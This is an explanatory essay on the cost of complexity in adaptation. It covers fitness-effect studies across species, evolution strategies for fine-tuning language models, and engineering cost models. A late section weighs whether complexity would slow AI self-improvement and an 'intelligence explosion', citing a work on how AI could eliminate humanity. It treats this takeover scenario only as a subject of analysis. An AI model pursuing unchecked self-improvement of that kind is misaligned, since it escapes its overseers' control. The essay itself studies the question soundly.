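*Synonymous* mutations in a gene don't change the protein it encodes and usually have little effect on fitness, so their frequencies in a population mostly reflect drift and past changes in population size. The same history affects protein-changing mutations, but selection has also kept the harmful ones rare. Researchers first fit a population history to the synonymous mutations, then look for the distribution of fitness effects that best explains why so few protein-changing mutations are common.

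Researchers usually describe the harmful effects of mutations with a gamma distribution. Its *shape parameter* is higher when mutations are more alike in the harm they do. In Fisher's model, this parameter rises with the number of traits that each mutation affects.

The method has known weaknesses. *Inference of the Distribution of Selection Coefficients for New Nonsynonymous Mutations* (Kim, Huber and Lohmueller, 2017) warns that moderately and strongly harmful mutations rarely appear in small samples, which makes estimates for them unreliable. *The impact of non-neutral synonymous mutations when inferring selection on nonsynonymous mutations* (Martinez i Zurita, Kyriazis and Lohmueller, 2025) examines what happens if selection also acts on the synonymous variants.

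Estimating the rate of adaptation also requires comparison with a related species. ω is the rate at which protein-changing differences have accumulated between the two species, relative to synonymous ones. Variation within a species can be used to estimate roughly what ω would be without adaptation, because beneficial mutations spread too fast to make up much of that variation. Subtracting this estimate, ωₙₐ, from ω gives the rate of adaptive substitution, ωₐ. Many studies instead report α, the proportion of protein changes that were adaptive, which equals ωₐ divided by ω.

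Two species can have the same ωₐ but different values of α. Suppose a fly has an ω of 0.15 and an ωₙₐ of 0.05, while a mammal has 0.30 and 0.20. Both have an ωₐ of 0.10, but α is 67% in the fly and 33% in the mammal, because drift has fixed more slightly harmful mutations in the mammal's smaller population. *Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice* (Halligan, Oliver and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates of α of at least 50% in fruit flies and at most 13% in humans and their close relatives, but this difference alone does not show that humans adapt more slowly.

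### Humans and fruit flies

In *Determining the factors driving selective effects of new nonsynonymous mutations*, Huber, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested five explanations of why mutations have the effects they do by comparing 112 people from Nigeria with 197 fruit fly lines from Zambia.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional importance of proteins | Selection coefficients have the same distribution in both species | The distributions differ |
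| Protein stability | Selection coefficients multiplied by population size have the same distribution | The distributions differ |
| Back-mutation | Effects have the same average size, whether helpful or harmful | They are about 55 times larger in humans |
| Robustness | Complex organisms buffer mutations, which then do less harm | Mutations do 70 to 110 times more harm in humans |
| Fisher's model | Mutations do more harm in complex organisms, and more of them help in small populations | Both hold |

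In humans, 55% of new protein-changing mutations reduce fitness by more than 0.1%, compared with 5% in flies. When Huber and colleagues added smaller samples from mice and a wild yeast, mutations were again more harmful on average in species presumed to be more complex.

They estimated that 14% of new protein-changing mutations are beneficial in humans and 1.5% in flies, as the drift-load argument predicts. The fly estimate is weakly supported, because a model without beneficial mutations fitted the fly data about as well. The fitted model also implies a long-term population size of 2,476 for humans, within a factor of three of the 7,070 inferred from synonymous variants. For flies it implies 84 million, 30 times the figure from synonymous variants.

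Humans have much smaller populations than flies, so it is hard to separate the effects of population size and complexity by comparing the two species. Comparing genes within one species avoids this problem because the genes share a population. Huber and colleagues assumed that genes active in many tissues affect more traits than genes active in only a few. Mutations in the broadly active genes did more harm on average, and the harm varied less, as Fisher's model predicts.

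This is good evidence that complexity influences fitness effects, but it doesn't measure how fast species adapt. It also fits poorly with Orr's assumption that mutations have equal total length, under which mutations near the optimum would be equally harmful in both species. If the change per trait were constant instead and nothing else differed, humans would need 70 to 110 times as many traits as flies to explain the result. Other differences between the species probably contribute.

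### Mouse, fruit fly and yeast

Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, made the comparison both between species and between genes. They ranked the mouse as the most complex of their three species and yeast as the least.

| | Mouse | Fruit fly | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes sampled | 10 | 69 | 8 |
| Effective population size | 580,000 | 1.36 million | 9.4 million |
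| Mean harm, scaled by population size | Intermediate | Highest | Lowest |
| Shape parameter | Intermediate | Lowest | Highest |
| Share of mutations that help | Higher than in the fly | Lowest | Higher than in the fly |
| Adaptive substitution rate ωₐ | Lower than in yeast | Lower than in yeast | Highest |

Only the last row matches the prediction from the cost of complexity. The mouse should have had the greatest mean harm and the greatest shape parameter, but it had neither, and the shape parameter was greatest in yeast.

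The mismatch in mean harm may be smaller than it looks, because Yıldırım and James report harm multiplied by population size, whereas Huber and colleagues compared the selection coefficients themselves. If Yıldırım and James's figures are divided by the population sizes in the table, yeast still has the least harm, and the mouse has more than the fly unless the fly's scaled figure is more than 2.3 times the mouse's. Scaling does not affect the shape parameter, so the mismatch in that parameter remains.

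The share of beneficial mutations matched neither prediction when species were compared by complexity, but it did match the efficiency of selection. Yıldırım and James measured that efficiency as the diversity at sites where every mutation changes the protein, divided by the diversity at sites where none does. The ratio was 0.10 in flies, 0.16 in mice and 0.15 in yeast, so selection is most efficient in flies. Flies should therefore be closest to their optimum and have the fewest beneficial mutations available. With only three species, though, the same one would have both the lowest ratio and the lowest share of beneficial mutations by chance one time in three.

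### Genes under weak and strong constraint

A single gene contains too few variants to estimate its distribution of fitness effects from, so Yıldırım and James pooled similar genes. They trained a machine-learning model on thousands of features, such as how active a gene is, how many other proteins its product interacts with and how little its sequence has changed among related species. They combined the model's predictions with the frequencies of protein-changing variants to estimate each gene's *selective constraint*, or how harmful a mutation in that gene typically is. They then sorted the genes into four classes.

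In mice, the diversity ratio was 0.005 in the most constrained class of genes and 0.54 in the least constrained. In all three species, mutations in more constrained genes did more harm, and the amount of harm varied less. Beneficial mutations became rarer as constraint increased, and the best model for the most constrained class included none. More constrained genes also tended to be more active and better connected, which earlier studies had associated with pleiotropy. If more constrained genes do affect more traits, all these trends agree with Fisher's model.

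The rate of adaptation, ωₐ, did not simply fall as constraint increased. When Yıldırım and James divided the genes into four classes, ωₐ peaked under moderately low constraint in mice and flies and was similar across the three less constrained classes in yeast. With 10 or 15 classes, it was highest at intermediate constraint in all three species.

Lourenço, Galtier and Glémin had predicted in 2011 that adaptation always slows as the organism gains traits, but is fastest when each mutation affects an intermediate number of them. Another explanation for the peak at intermediate values, which doesn't involve pleiotropy, is that a gene that hardly affects fitness offers little to gain, while a gene that tolerates almost no change offers few improvements. The estimates fit this too, since beneficial mutations had their largest effects at intermediate constraint but were more common at low constraint.

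Part of the agreement with Fisher's model comes from the method. Yıldırım and James sorted genes by the estimated harm of mutations and then measured harm from the same protein-changing variants, so mean harm was almost bound to rise with constraint. Their finding that harm was more uniform in constrained genes is better evidence for the model.

Constraint is also an indirect measure of pleiotropy. A very active gene may tolerate few changes because the cell makes so much of its protein, even if the protein affects only one trait. Conservation among species accounted for 30% to 52% of the features' influence on the average predicted constraint, and protein interactions for only 2% to 9%. A model without the conservation features sorted the genes into nearly the same classes, but this doesn't show that the classes measure how many traits a gene affects.

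Yıldırım and James suggest ranking species' complexity by their proportions of strongly and weakly constrained genes. Mice had the largest share of strongly constrained genes and yeast the largest share of weakly constrained ones. However, the constraint classes have the same boundaries in every species, so this ranking is largely another way of saying that mutations do more harm in mice. It cannot be used as an independent measure of complexity to test that claim.

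### Why adaptive substitution rates are hard to interpret

Population size alone could explain why yeast had the highest ωₐ. By the 2s rule, a mutation with advantage s is 4Ns times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one in a population with two copies of each gene. If a share p of mutations has that advantage, then

ωₐ ≈ 4Nps.

The yeast population is 16 times as large as the mouse population, so with identical beneficial mutations its ωₐ would be 16 times as high. Actual rates rise less steeply with population size once beneficial mutations are common enough to compete with each other. Across the three species, the larger the population, the lower the presumed complexity.

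In *Is adaptation limited by mutation?*, Rousselle, Simion and colleagues (2020) found signs of both effects in 50 animal species from ten groups, using genetic diversity as a proxy for population size. Among close relatives, which presumably have similar complexity, species with more diversity adapted faster. The rhesus macaque, for example, has three times the diversity of humans and an ωₐ more than three times as high. The relationship was strong in groups with low diversity, such as primates and rodents, and almost flat in flies and mussels. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* likewise reports that proteins adapt at about the same rate in two fly species with different population sizes.

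Across the ten groups, diversity did not predict faster adaptation. Primates and ants had a higher ωₐ than mussels and fruit flies, although the overall trend was weak and reversed in one analysis. Yıldırım and James cite this survey as support for slower adaptation in complex animals, but the higher ωₐ in primates than in flies suggests the opposite.

Estimates for the same species also vary with the method. Zhen, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Greater strength of selection and higher proportion of beneficial amino acid changing*, obtained an ωₐ of 0.07 for humans, 0.09 for flies and 0.10 for mice. They then excluded mutations affected by an inheritance bias that favours the DNA letters G and C, or by unusually frequent mutation at certain sites, because both can distort the comparison. The estimate for mice fell to 0.02, while the one for humans rose to 0.08. Like Yıldırım and James,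 they compared mice with rats.

The high rate in yeast is also uncertain because it is based on eight genomes of one species. *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast* studied the related *Saccharomyces paradoxus* and found that the best model contained no beneficial mutations.

A more basic difficulty is that ωₐ reflects the number of adaptive substitutions but not how much each one contributes to adaptation. In Orr's adaptive walks, halving the distance to the optimum takes about 11 substitutions in an organism with 25 traits and 43 in one with 100. If both organisms keep up with the same environmental change, the complex one will have about four times as many adaptive substitutions. Rousselle and colleagues cite simulations of Fisher's model in which ωₐ rose with the number of dimensions. A complex species could therefore have a high ωₐ without adapting fast,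 although a low ωₐ could still mean that it adapts slowly.

Generation time is another complication. Rousselle and colleagues found a somewhat higher ωₐ in longer-lived animals and suggest that their environment may change more per generation. Mice, flies and yeast differ greatly in generation time, so they may also differ in how much they need to adapt to their surroundings.

### What a decisive comparison would need

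A better test would compare many independent pairs of related species, where the two species in each pair differ in complexity but have similar population sizes and generation times. If complexity had no effect, the chance that the simpler species would adapt faster in all of ten such pairs would be about one in a thousand.

To test whether complex species adapt more slowly, researchers would have to measure complexity separately from the rate of adaptation, for instance from the drift load of populations kept at several sizes. They would also have to measure adaptation as fitness gained over time. In the laboratory, they could place equal-sized populations of short-lived organisms in environments that reduce their fitness equally, then record how fast each recovers. For wild species, they would need large samples of genomes and a way to distinguish repairs of drift damage from responses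 to new conditions.

The test within genomes is more feasible because experiments that disable genes one at a time already provide direct, if imperfect, counts of the traits each gene affects. Researchers could compare the adaptation rates of genes with equal constraint but different trait counts to test whether pleiotropy affects adaptation independently of constraint.

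## Random search in neural networks with billions of parameters

A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical settings called *weights* or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers have more than doubled the accuracy of a network with 7 billion weights on an arithmetic task by testing about 15,000 random variants. If each weight counted as one dimension of the sphere model, the (1+1) evolution strategy would need about 3.4 trials per weight to halve its distance to the optimum, or about 24 billion trials for this network.

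Engineers normally train networks by *backpropagation*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. One calculation gives the slope in every direction, whereas testing a random variant gives a single score.

### From video games to language models

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. In each round they made many copies of a network, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies. They then changed the original weights by an average of the noise, weighted by the scores. The processors could regenerate one another's noise from shared random seeds, so they only had to exchange scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on a single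 machine. On Atari, the method did better than an established reinforcement learning algorithm in 23 games and worse in 28.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) used random search to *fine-tune* language models with up to 66 billion parameters, which means training already trained models further on a particular task. Their method, MeZO, tests one random change and its exact opposite, then moves towards the better one in proportion to the difference. With a model of 13 billion parameters, the best variant of MeZO came within one percentage point of backpropagation, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, while using a twelfth of the memory.

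Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a method closer to that of Salimans and colleagues, but with only 30 variants per round. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen and Llama families on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared this method with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which sample answers from one model and use backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely. All the methods had the same total number of evaluations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

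| Model and number of parameters | Before | PPO | GRPO (30 answers per group) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
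| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best in every row, even though Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for it on all models and chose the best of four settings for each reinforcement learning run. But Countdown was their only reasoning task. In a second experiment, they used just two example questions to train a model to give short answers.

### Later comparisons and criticisms

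A separate group, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), found more mixed results in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, which gave GRPO and an evolution strategy the same amount of computation on two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO improved models more, on average, when they had one attempt at each question. The evolution strategy did better when only one of 16 or 32 attempts had to be correct. On the easier set, GRPO left the models worse than before on both multiple-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Random search therefore works on more than Countdown, but its large lead on single answers in Countdown may not be typical.

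The population of 30 is much larger than the single pair of opposite changes that MeZO uses. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the scores. MeZO usually works with a finely graded measure of error, while an answer to a Countdown problem is either right or wrong, so two variants often tie. Another problem is that Qiu and colleagues rescale the scores in each round by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. With only two variants, this always gives +1 and −1 unless they tie, so a difference due to chance causes as large a step as a real one.

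*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" in large language models, because almost none of a random step points in the useful direction. The rest of the step is sideways movement, which is also what makes large mutations harmful in Fisher's model.

### Averaging estimates a slope

Random search can make progress even when every variant is worse than its parent. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 small Sudoku puzzles. Early on, many of the 30 variants in each round scored higher than their parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving, whereas a (1+1) strategy would have stopped.

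In billions of dimensions, random steps drawn from the same distribution have almost exactly the same length. If the surface curves equally in all directions, the curvature lowers every variant's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss. The remaining differences partly reflect how far each variant moved uphill, so the method moves towards variants that scored above average and away from the others.

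Let d be the number of weights, N the number of variants and α the step setting. On an even slope without measurement noise, the averaged step moves uphill by α on average and sideways by about

α√(d/N).

Using more variants reduces only the sideways movement, as with Beyer's averaging of several parents. With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the sideways part is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. *Hyper-ES* is therefore right about the geometry, but the harm from sideways movement depends on how strongly the surface curves in those directions.

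Dailey and colleagues tested whether averaging helped by following only the best of the 30 variants, with its step shortened to the usual length. The model improved, but more slowly. They also tried much weaker noise, which produced more variants that beat their parent but again slowed training. Scores vary irregularly even between nearly identical networks, and this variation hid the small differences between good and bad directions.

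### Few directions matter for the task

Qiu's settings show that a sphere with 7 billion equal dimensions would be a poor model of fine-tuning. With α = 0.0005, each averaged step is about 7.6 units long, but it makes at most about 0.0005 units of useful movement. On a sphere, such a step would help only if the optimum were more than 58,000 units away. Over 500 rounds, the useful movement adds up to about 0.25 units, which would shorten that distance by less than 0.001%. Yet accuracy improved greatly, which implies that the surface is almost flat in most directions.

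Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts one number from several inputs, and someone duplicates every input, doubling the number of weights. Only the sum of each pair of weights affects the prediction, so the problem is no harder as long as the noise and learning rate are reduced.

Malladi and colleagues turned this idea into a theory. Let g be the slope of the error, T the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and h the curvature along g. A MeZO step with step setting η reduces the error by η|g|² on average through its downhill movement, but curvature adds back

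½η²|g|²(T + 2h).

With the best η, the average reduction is |g|²/(2(T + 2h)). Gradient descent, which moves straight down the slope, can achieve |g|²/(2h). If the slope lies along the most curved direction, with curvature ℓ, MeZO is therefore slower by a factor of

(T + 2ℓ)/ℓ = r + 2, where r = T/ℓ.

This r is the *effective rank* of the curvature. On a sphere all the curvatures are equal, so r is the number of weights, and the slowdown is as bad as the classical theory predicts. But suppose a network has a billion weights, and the curvature is 1 along a hundred directions and 10⁻⁸ along the rest. Then T and r are both about 110. If the weak curvatures were a hundred times as large, r would be about 1,100. The combined curvature of the weak directions therefore matters, even if no single one has a noticeable effect.

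Averaging 30 pairs of opposite changes in each round reduces the slowdown in this example, counted in rounds, from 112-fold to about 4.7-fold. But the total number of pairs tested for every step of gradient descent rises slightly, from 112 to 141. The engineers' larger populations likewise reduced the number of rounds but not the number of trials.

Malladi and colleagues assumed that the curvature of a large model has low rank, because measuring it would have taken too much computation. They based this assumption on measurements in other networks and on reports that fine-tuning can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions. In their own experiments, tuning only a small fraction of the parameters barely sped up learning, which fits the theory.

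Later evidence is also indirect:

- *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) restricted the random changes to simpler patterns and beat MeZO in 10 of 12 comparisons on models with 30 and 66 billion parameters. This suggests that the slope has a simple structure, which is not quite the same as a low rank of the curvature.
- Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller populations, the opposite of what a cost proportional to parameter count would predict. They also found that a small subset of the larger weight changes accounted for the improvement.
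- According to Dailey and colleagues, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the total movement of the weights matched a random walk to within a few percent. Nearly all of it was therefore irrelevant to the task, yet the models improved.

The Sudoku experiment suggests a lower limit on the number of directions that matter. In the quadratic model that Dailey and colleagues use, the effective rank is at least 2k² if the parent scores k standard deviations above the average variant. Late in training the gap was several standard deviations, and a gap of three would mean a rank of at least 18. The true rank could be much higher, because the slope and the irregular fluctuations also spread out the scores.

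### Pre-training has done most of the work

Developers *pre-train* a language model to predict text, using backpropagation and very large amounts of data, before it is fine-tuned. Random search then has to adjust abilities that the model largely has already. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a text prompt, which makes the task resemble the text prediction the model learned in pre-training.

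In the experiments by Dailey and colleagues, stronger noise hardly changed the variants' average score at the start of fine-tuning, but after 100 rounds it consistently lowered the average. As in Fisher's model, random changes became less likely to help as the network improved.

Training from scratch is much harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) developed a faster way to test many variants and used it to train a small language model from random weights. They tried population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576 and concluded that pre-training needs large populations, and that methods like MeZO are therefore unsuitable for it. Their model reached a slightly lower prediction error than one trained by backpropagation, but the two models had different designs, so this does not show that random search learns better.

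Small populations can still succeed on easy problems. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 weights from scratch to recognize handwritten digits, using only 16 variants per round. Recognizing digits is far simpler than modelling language.

### What dimension still costs

Even after pre-training, random search usually needs many more steps than backpropagation. Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO for 100,000 steps on a medium-sized model and backpropagation for 1,000. On a larger model, they ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and backpropagation for 625. Each MeZO step takes less computation, however, and with a 30-billion-parameter model MeZO needed half as many hours of processor time as backpropagation in their implementation. Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much data as the established algorithm to match it on most Atari games.

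Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. This doesn't contradict the other results, because reinforcement learning also learns from a score for each complete answer. Backpropagation has a much greater advantage when the correct output is known, because it can then calculate the slope of the error directly.

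The noise also has to shrink as the number of weights, d, grows. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the change per weight must shrink faster than 1/√d for the average step to approach the true slope. If it shrinks more slowly, the average step can grow without limit, even on some smooth surfaces.

### Why the number of parameters is not n

These results rule out using a raw parameter count as n in Fisher's model, but they do not refute the model's mathematics. A weight is more like a site in an organism's DNA than like a trait, because many weights can change without noticeably affecting what the network does. Dailey and colleagues also use a second definition of effective rank, which is Martin and Lenormand's formula for effective dimensionality with curvatures in place of the λs.

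The relevant n also depends on the task. Directions that are flat for Sudoku may matter for other abilities, and random search keeps moving the network along them. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of earlier abilities to this movement. Ba and colleagues disagree and attribute the loss to overfitting on small training sets. In their experiments, models with suitable settings mostly kept their other abilities despite large changes in the weights. If they are right, many of the directions are flat for the other abilities too. A score that covered more abilities could still raise n, just as n rises when an environment exposes more of an organism's traits to selection.

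## Whether the cost applies to systems that improve their own designs

Random search changes a network's weights without regard to what each change will do. A system that redesigns itself could instead choose its changes, which might let it avoid some of the cost of complexity. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which the improvements from each round add to the capacity for further improvement. The cycle can involve AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, so it does not require one program that rewrites itself.

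### Why complexity might slow designers too

The parts of a working system depend on one another, so changing one part can break others. Suppose each part that depends on the changed one independently has a 5% chance of failing. If there are ten such parts, they all keep working about 60% of the time, but if there are a hundred, they all keep working only about 0.6% of the time. The designer must then repair the damage or try something else, so each improvement takes more work as the system gains connections. A more skilled designer may do less damage but still has to deal with those connections.

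*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* raises the possibility that high intelligence requires high complexity, which would bring diminishing returns. Rising complexity would stop self-improvement only if it made design difficulty rise steeply enough with capability. Suppose that difficulty rises with the square of capability, and that a team with capability 1 builds a system with capability 2. That system can build a successor with capability 2.83, which can build one with 3.36, but capability never exceeds 4. If difficulty rose only in proportion to capability, each system could build one twice as capable.

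In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in reply to Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technological progress would keep accelerating. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their point that the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. He thought researchers were unlikely to gain the necessary understanding by 2045.

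Unlike Fisher's model, which deals with random changes, the complexity brake concerns understanding. People can improve things without understanding them, as plant breeders did long before anyone knew about genes. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) similarly replied that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Developers have since trained language models whose inner workings they only partly understand. But a system that chooses its changes by predicting their effects needs some understanding of its own design, so the brake could still slow it.

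### Engineers compared with natural selection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is more optimistic about how fast a system could improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to redesign itself. He argues that any given improvement should be easier for engineers than for natural selection.

One reason is that natural selection loses most improvements and spreads the rest slowly. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage needs around 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines had taken a thousand generations and had only a 4% chance of adoption.

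Natural selection also has to build adaptations in sequence. If mutation B helps only in the presence of mutation A, A must become common before selection can favour B, whereas an engineer can design both changes at once. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but very rare in living things because evolution seldom finds useful intermediate forms.

These are good reasons to think that engineers need less effort at each stage, but they don't show how fast the effort rises. An engineer might need a thousandth of the effort that evolution needs and still find each stage ten times as hard as the one before. Yudkowsky accepts that effort could rise differently for engineers than for evolution, but he thinks it improbable that engineers would find the last steps to human intelligence unusually hard when evolution took them comparatively quickly.

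He also sees no sign in the fossil record that our ancestors' brains became harder to improve. This is weak evidence about the cost of complexity, because human brains look mostly like enlarged chimpanzee brains, so the number of traits under selection may hardly have changed. That similarity does count against the premise that greater intelligence needs much greater complexity, since a large gain in ability apparently required few new parts.

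### What the biological result needs

The full cost of complexity in Orr's model depends on four conditions:

- Mutations arise without regard to their effects.
- Each mutation changes many traits.
- The population is approaching a fixed optimum that is fairly close.
- Drift removes many small improvements.

A designer who can predict effects escapes the first condition. In a random step, the part that points towards the optimum is typically only 1/√n of the total length. Suppose a designer can make this part a fraction ρ of every step. A step of length r then changes the squared distance to the optimum from z² to

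z² − 2ρrz + r².

The best length is r = ρz, which multiplies the distance by √(1 − ρ²). The number of traits, n, affects this factor only through ρ, so the cost of complexity disappears if ρ stays the same as n grows. The table shows how many trials are needed to halve the distance to the optimum in this case, with random search, and with predictions that get worse in more complex systems.

| Number of traits n | Random search, (1+1) strategy | Prediction with ρ = 0.1 | Prediction with ρ = 1/√n |
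|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 340 | 140 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 34,000 | 140 | 14,000 |

A value of 0.1 is a modest level of foresight, because such steps are only 6° from purely sideways. Even so, with 10,000 traits it reduces the number of trials about 240-fold. In the last column, the number of trials is again proportional to n, even though every step helps. If a system becomes harder to predict as it grows, as in the complexity brake, the cost of complexity can return without any random mutation.

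Isolating changes from one another weakens the second condition. In the earlier example of an organism with ten blocks of ten traits, only one mutation in ten fell in the block that needed correction. A designer who can identify that block can make every change there and avoid that tenfold loss. If all ten blocks need work, the total effort still grows with the number of blocks, but several teams or AI agents can work on them at once.

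Some designs are hard to divide this way. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, discuss the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation. Computer chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep one component from disturbing another. Machines that process a lot of power need closely matched components, and they produce side effects, such as heat, at similarly high power. An AI system presents both situations, since its program code can consist of fairly separate modules while one weight in its neural network may affect many abilities.

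A distant optimum removes only part of the cost of complexity. Nearly half of all random changes help when the optimum is far away, but the part of each change that moves toward it still shrinks as traits are added. A designer has another advantage, which is the ability to abandon a design and start a different one, while the population in Fisher's model can only approach a single peak.

Saving old versions protects a designer against drift, because the designer can restore the old version if a new one performs worse. The number of trials then grows with n instead of n², as in evolution strategies, if the steps always have the best length. Unreliable tests can bring chance back. Suppose an old version succeeds at 50% of tasks and a new one at 50.5%, and each attempts its own random sample of 500 tasks. The new version will score higher only about 55% of the time. Each version would have to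 attempt about 80,000 tasks for the difference to be twice its standard error. A gain half as large would require four times as many.

Selection by tests can also favour designs that are too complex for their task. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, simulated populations of mathematical functions that responded to signals from an environment. The fittest function in any one generation usually came from the most complex group, but often because it happened to fit temporary noise. In the long run, the group that took over was usually about as complex as the environment. Frequent changes in the environment favoured simpler functions. All the functions were present from the start, so the simulations do not show how hard it is to find improvements in a complex design.

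### How connected components slow improvement

The engineering model closest to Orr's calculation is about the cost of manufactured products. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; published in a journal in 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues simplified an earlier model by Philip Auerswald and others. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces this approach to John Muth, who in 1986 described workers reducing costs through experience and random search.

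A product in the model has n components, and a change to any one of them affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

1. Choose a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the d − 1 components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise keep the old ones.

Suppose a design has a single component whose cost c lies between 0 and 1, and that each attempt to improve it is equally likely to produce any cost in this range. The new version is cheaper with probability c, and when it is cheaper, it saves c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2. When the cost has fallen to a tenth of its maximum, the expected saving per attempt is a hundredth of what it was at the maximum.

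With two connected components, both new costs usually have to be low at the same time. If the two costs are the coordinates of a point in a square, the points whose sum is below the current total C form a triangle with area C²/2, provided C is no greater than 1. Halving C makes success four times as rare. With d components, the chance of success is proportional to Cᵈ and the average saving is proportional to C, so the expected saving is proportional to Cᵈ⁺¹. After many attempts, t, the cost falls approximately as

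C ∝ t^(−1/d).

The model also allows for components that are hard to improve even on their own. If the chance of finding a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the exponent becomes −1/(γd).

| γd | Cost after twice as many attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 71% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 79% | 8-fold |
| 6 | 89% | 64-fold |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024-fold |

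For example, suppose a product costs $100 after 1,000 attempts. If γd is 3, reducing the cost to $50 takes 8,000 attempts in total. If each change affects twice as many components, γd is 6 and the total rises to 64,000.

McNerney and colleagues note that many industries report costs falling to about 80% of their previous level each time total production doubles, which matches γd = 3. This match provides little evidence about complexity, because many combinations of γ and d have a product of 3. Production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts at improvement.

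The total number of components does not affect the exponent, so the costs of two products with the same d fall along the same kind of curve even if one has ten components and the other has 30. The product with 30 components needs about three times as many attempts to reach the same fraction of its original cost. This resembles Orr's model with separate blocks of traits, where the size and number of blocks also have different effects.

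If some components have more connections than others, the hardest one to improve eventually determines how fast the whole design improves. Suppose improving most components requires changing two components, but improving one of them requires changing four. That component eventually accounts for most of the total cost, and the long-run exponent is the one for d = 4. Its improvements are rare but large, so the total cost falls in irregular jumps. A designer could speed up progress by reducing this component's connections.

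The model probably exaggerates the penalty for connections because it draws completely new costs at every attempt. With γd = 10, reducing the cost to a sixteenth multiplies the number of attempts by about a trillion. With ten variables, an evolution strategy that takes small steps from its current design can cut its distance from the optimum to a sixteenth in about 136 trials. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that starting each attempt from the current design could change their predictions. They also expect an intelligent designer to do better by using knowledge of science and earlier designs.

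Progress can be steady even when each improvement takes more attempts than the last. If γd is 3 and the number of attempts doubles every two years, the cost halves every six years, even though each halving takes eight times as many attempts as the one before. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* suggests that growing effort of this kind may explain much of the progress in computer chips. AI systems could likewise make up for the growing difficulty by running more copies, as long as computing power keeps growing.

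### Evidence from 27 technologies

McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their model with engineers' tables of which components affect which others, but such tables are scarce. Basnet and Magee found only one for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they estimated connections from the text of patents for 27 technologies, which improved by between 3% and 65% a year.

Basnet and Magee read 60 patents to find words that often signal conflicts between parts of a design. They chose six, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", then counted them in the 100 most cited patents for each technology. One capacitor patent, for example, describes how to prevent a leaking liquid from damaging nearby components.

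Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which corresponds to about 31% of the variation in rates. The probability of a correlation this strong by chance was 0.002.

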